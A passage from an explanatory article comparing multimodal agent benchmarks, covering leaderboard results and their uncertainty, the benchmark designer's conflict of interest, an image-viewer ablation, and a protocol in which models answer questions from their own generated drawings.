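| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3 | 71.9 | 96.4 | 47 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0 | 71.0 | 95.8 | 91 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2 | 69.3 | 95.2 | 29 | $6.03 |

All four models met more than 95% of the routine criteria by weight, but only a little over half of the harder "climb" criteria. On the climb criteria, Fable leads Carbon by 2.2 points, with a 95% range from −0.9 to 5.5, so the order of these two could be due to the choice of projects. Carbon's lead over Opus is even smaller. Its 4.1-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is more credible, with a range from 1.0 to 7.1.

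The models differed far more in how many tokens (pieces of text or image data) they processed than in the quality of their work. Fable processed 40 million tokens per project, nearly six times as many as Carbon and over 16 times as many as Astra. Singh and colleagues gave all four models the same tools and limits, but each model determined how often it checked its work.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a public leaderboard for its *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which includes more models and has the same top three. The company ran the two Claude models at the "max" setting and Carbon at "high", which may explain part of the difference in cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within ten points of Fable at $1.11 per project, about one twenty-ninth of Fable's cost on the leaderboard. These first results include four OpenAI models, but not GPT-6.2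 Astra.

The leaderboard also breaks down results, but by sector and file type instead of skill. Fable leads alone in four sectors and shares the lead in finance with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Opus leads in education and construction, Carbon in healthcare, Gemini 4 Argon in science, and Sonnet 5.5 narrowly in law and government. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from a Chinese company known for open-weight models, leads on projects whose final output is a text file.

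Each sector has only 20 projects, so these results are much less certain than the totals. Fable's lead over Carbon is uncertain by 3.2 points either way across all 200 projects. With only 20, it would be uncertain by about ten points (3.2 × √10), if scores vary as much within a sector as across the whole test. A hospital choosing between two models could rely on the healthcare result only if one had a large lead.

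Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were also among the four models whose failures determined which criteria count as hard. The headline score therefore overrepresents their weaknesses and probably places them slightly too low on the leaderboard.

### The author sells one of the models

Google designed the benchmark and sells access to Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon's release to developers, companies and consumers on the day the benchmark appeared. As Rijo points out, when Google announced the benchmark, it said that Carbon came second at a sixth of the winner's cost but did not name the winner, Anthropic's Fable.

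Several decisions limit Google's influence on the scores. An outside company runs the leaderboard with its own open-source software, the grader comes from OpenAI, and a competitor's model ranks first in the technical report. But Google decided which kinds of work to include and how to score them. Singh and colleagues also thank Carbon and Argon in their acknowledgments for helping to design the benchmark, so Carbon contributed to a test on which it was later ranked. It is unknown whether this made the projects easier for Carbon.

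Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI grader to avoid favouring Gemini. They see no sign that the grader favours OpenAI's models, since GPT-6 Astra came last. That is weak evidence, because Astra might have scored lower still with a neutral grader. Regrading the same files with models from other companies would be a better check.

### What happens without the image viewer

Singh and colleagues criticise earlier tests of office work because agents can often do the tasks without looking at anything. To check their own benchmark, they took away Carbon's tool for viewing pictures. Carbon scored about the same on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, with the tool (88.1%) and without it (88.2%). On the new benchmark, its score on the climb criteria fell by 5.9 points without the tool, and it needed 28% more turns.

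Carbon therefore kept about 89% of its climb score without viewing any pictures. It could still open the image files with code, and it found ways to turn them into text. In one project, it had to judge from a technical drawing whether a workshop could make a metal part. Without the viewer, it printed sections of the drawing as patterns of Braille dots, measured the distance between edges in pixels, and used the drawing's printed dimensions to work out the scale. One of two such runs did about as well as the runs with the viewer, but the other missed places where holes and walls were too close together.

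The same approach failed on photographs. In another project, the agent had to find road damage that an inspector had left out of the written log. With the viewer, it found the unlogged potholes every time and met 86.7% of the climb criteria, compared with 14.3% without the viewer. When it had no viewer, the agent printed the photo as a pattern of characters in which the pothole appeared as a dark cluster, but it didn't recognise the cluster as damage.

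On projects like this one, with photographs or medical images, removing the viewer lowered the score by 34 to 72 points. The average loss across all projects was 5.9 points, so if no project improved without the viewer, at most about one in six lost 34 points or more (5.9/34 ≈ 17%). Looking directly at the pictures is thus essential for a minority of projects, and for most of the others code can replace much of it, at a higher cost. Singh and colleagues tested only Carbon this way, and a model that is worse at programming might lose more.

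An agent can fail a visual task even when its model is good at interpreting images, because it may never look at the image. According to Singh and colleagues, agents tend to convert files to plain text and rely on error-prone text-reading programs, even when the model could look at the page directly. They suggest that training focused on programming causes this habit.

### Finding the step that went wrong

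An agent task can go wrong in more ways than an MM-Vet question, so its score measures something different. A wrong answer on MM-Vet comes from an error in perception, knowledge, reasoning or writing. An agent can also search for the wrong thing, overlook a file, write faulty code or run out of turns. A low score on the solar project could mean that the agent misread a map, or that it read every map correctly but broke a formula in the ranking. The score also depends on the software around the model, since an agent can zoom in on a drawing only if it has a tool for that.

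With so many possible causes, a total is even less informative about single skills than MM-Vet's. The criteria help a little, because each one checks a specific fact, and almost 30% of them have a note listing the other criteria they depend on. Suppose the first criterion checks a number read from a chart, the second a percentage calculated from it and the third a ranking based on the percentages. An agent that fails all three probably misread the chart, while one that fails only the last two probably miscalculated the percentage. The published scores count every criterion separately despite these links, so an agent can lose points several times for one misread number.

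Unlike a single answer, an agent's work also leaves a record of its steps. If the girl at the board were part of an agent task, the record might show that the model had enlarged the picture around the wrong child. In the road project, the record shows that the agent had the right photograph and printed the right part of it, so it must have failed to recognise what was there. But reading these records takes time, because a model like Fable averages 129 turns per project. Singh and colleagues describe only two projects in detail, both to compare Carbon with and without the viewer. These cases do not explain why agents that can see the pictures still miss almost half of the harder criteria.

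Another benchmark checks a model's intermediate steps. Flecto's *Agentic-MME* (2026), a summary of a test from April, describes 418 tasks with more than 2,000 checkpoints, which cover how a model uses tools to transform images and find outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, 56.3%, compared with 93.8% for people. On the hardest of the three levels, the best model reached only 23.0%. Gemini 3 Pro is about a year old, so the gap may well have narrowed. Checkpoints like these would show which steps newer models had improved on.

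### A model that answers from its own drawing

In *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (August 2026) proposed a fixed chain of steps for testing models that can both interpret and create images. The model describes a picture, draws a new picture from its description alone, and then answers a question about the original by looking at its own drawing. "Model-internal" means that the model does every step itself, without an outside grader. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, which can be divided by the model's score on the original pictures to show how much accuracy remains. The six open models tested averaged 59% to 74% on the original pictures of four benchmarks but only 44% to 53% on their own drawings. Models with similar scores on the originals could differ widely on their drawings. On questions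 about text in images, UniWorld-V1 fell from 81.3% to 28.7% and OmniGen2 from 79.4% to 56.6%. Zhang and colleagues also replaced individual steps. A stronger image generator raised the scores on a sample of these questions by 12 to 39 points, while a different model for the descriptions changed them by about three points at most. But OmniGen2 scored only 60.1% when it answered from its description without drawing anything, so most of its loss came before the drawing. It had to write a short description before it knew the question, and probably left out words that the question turned out to be about.
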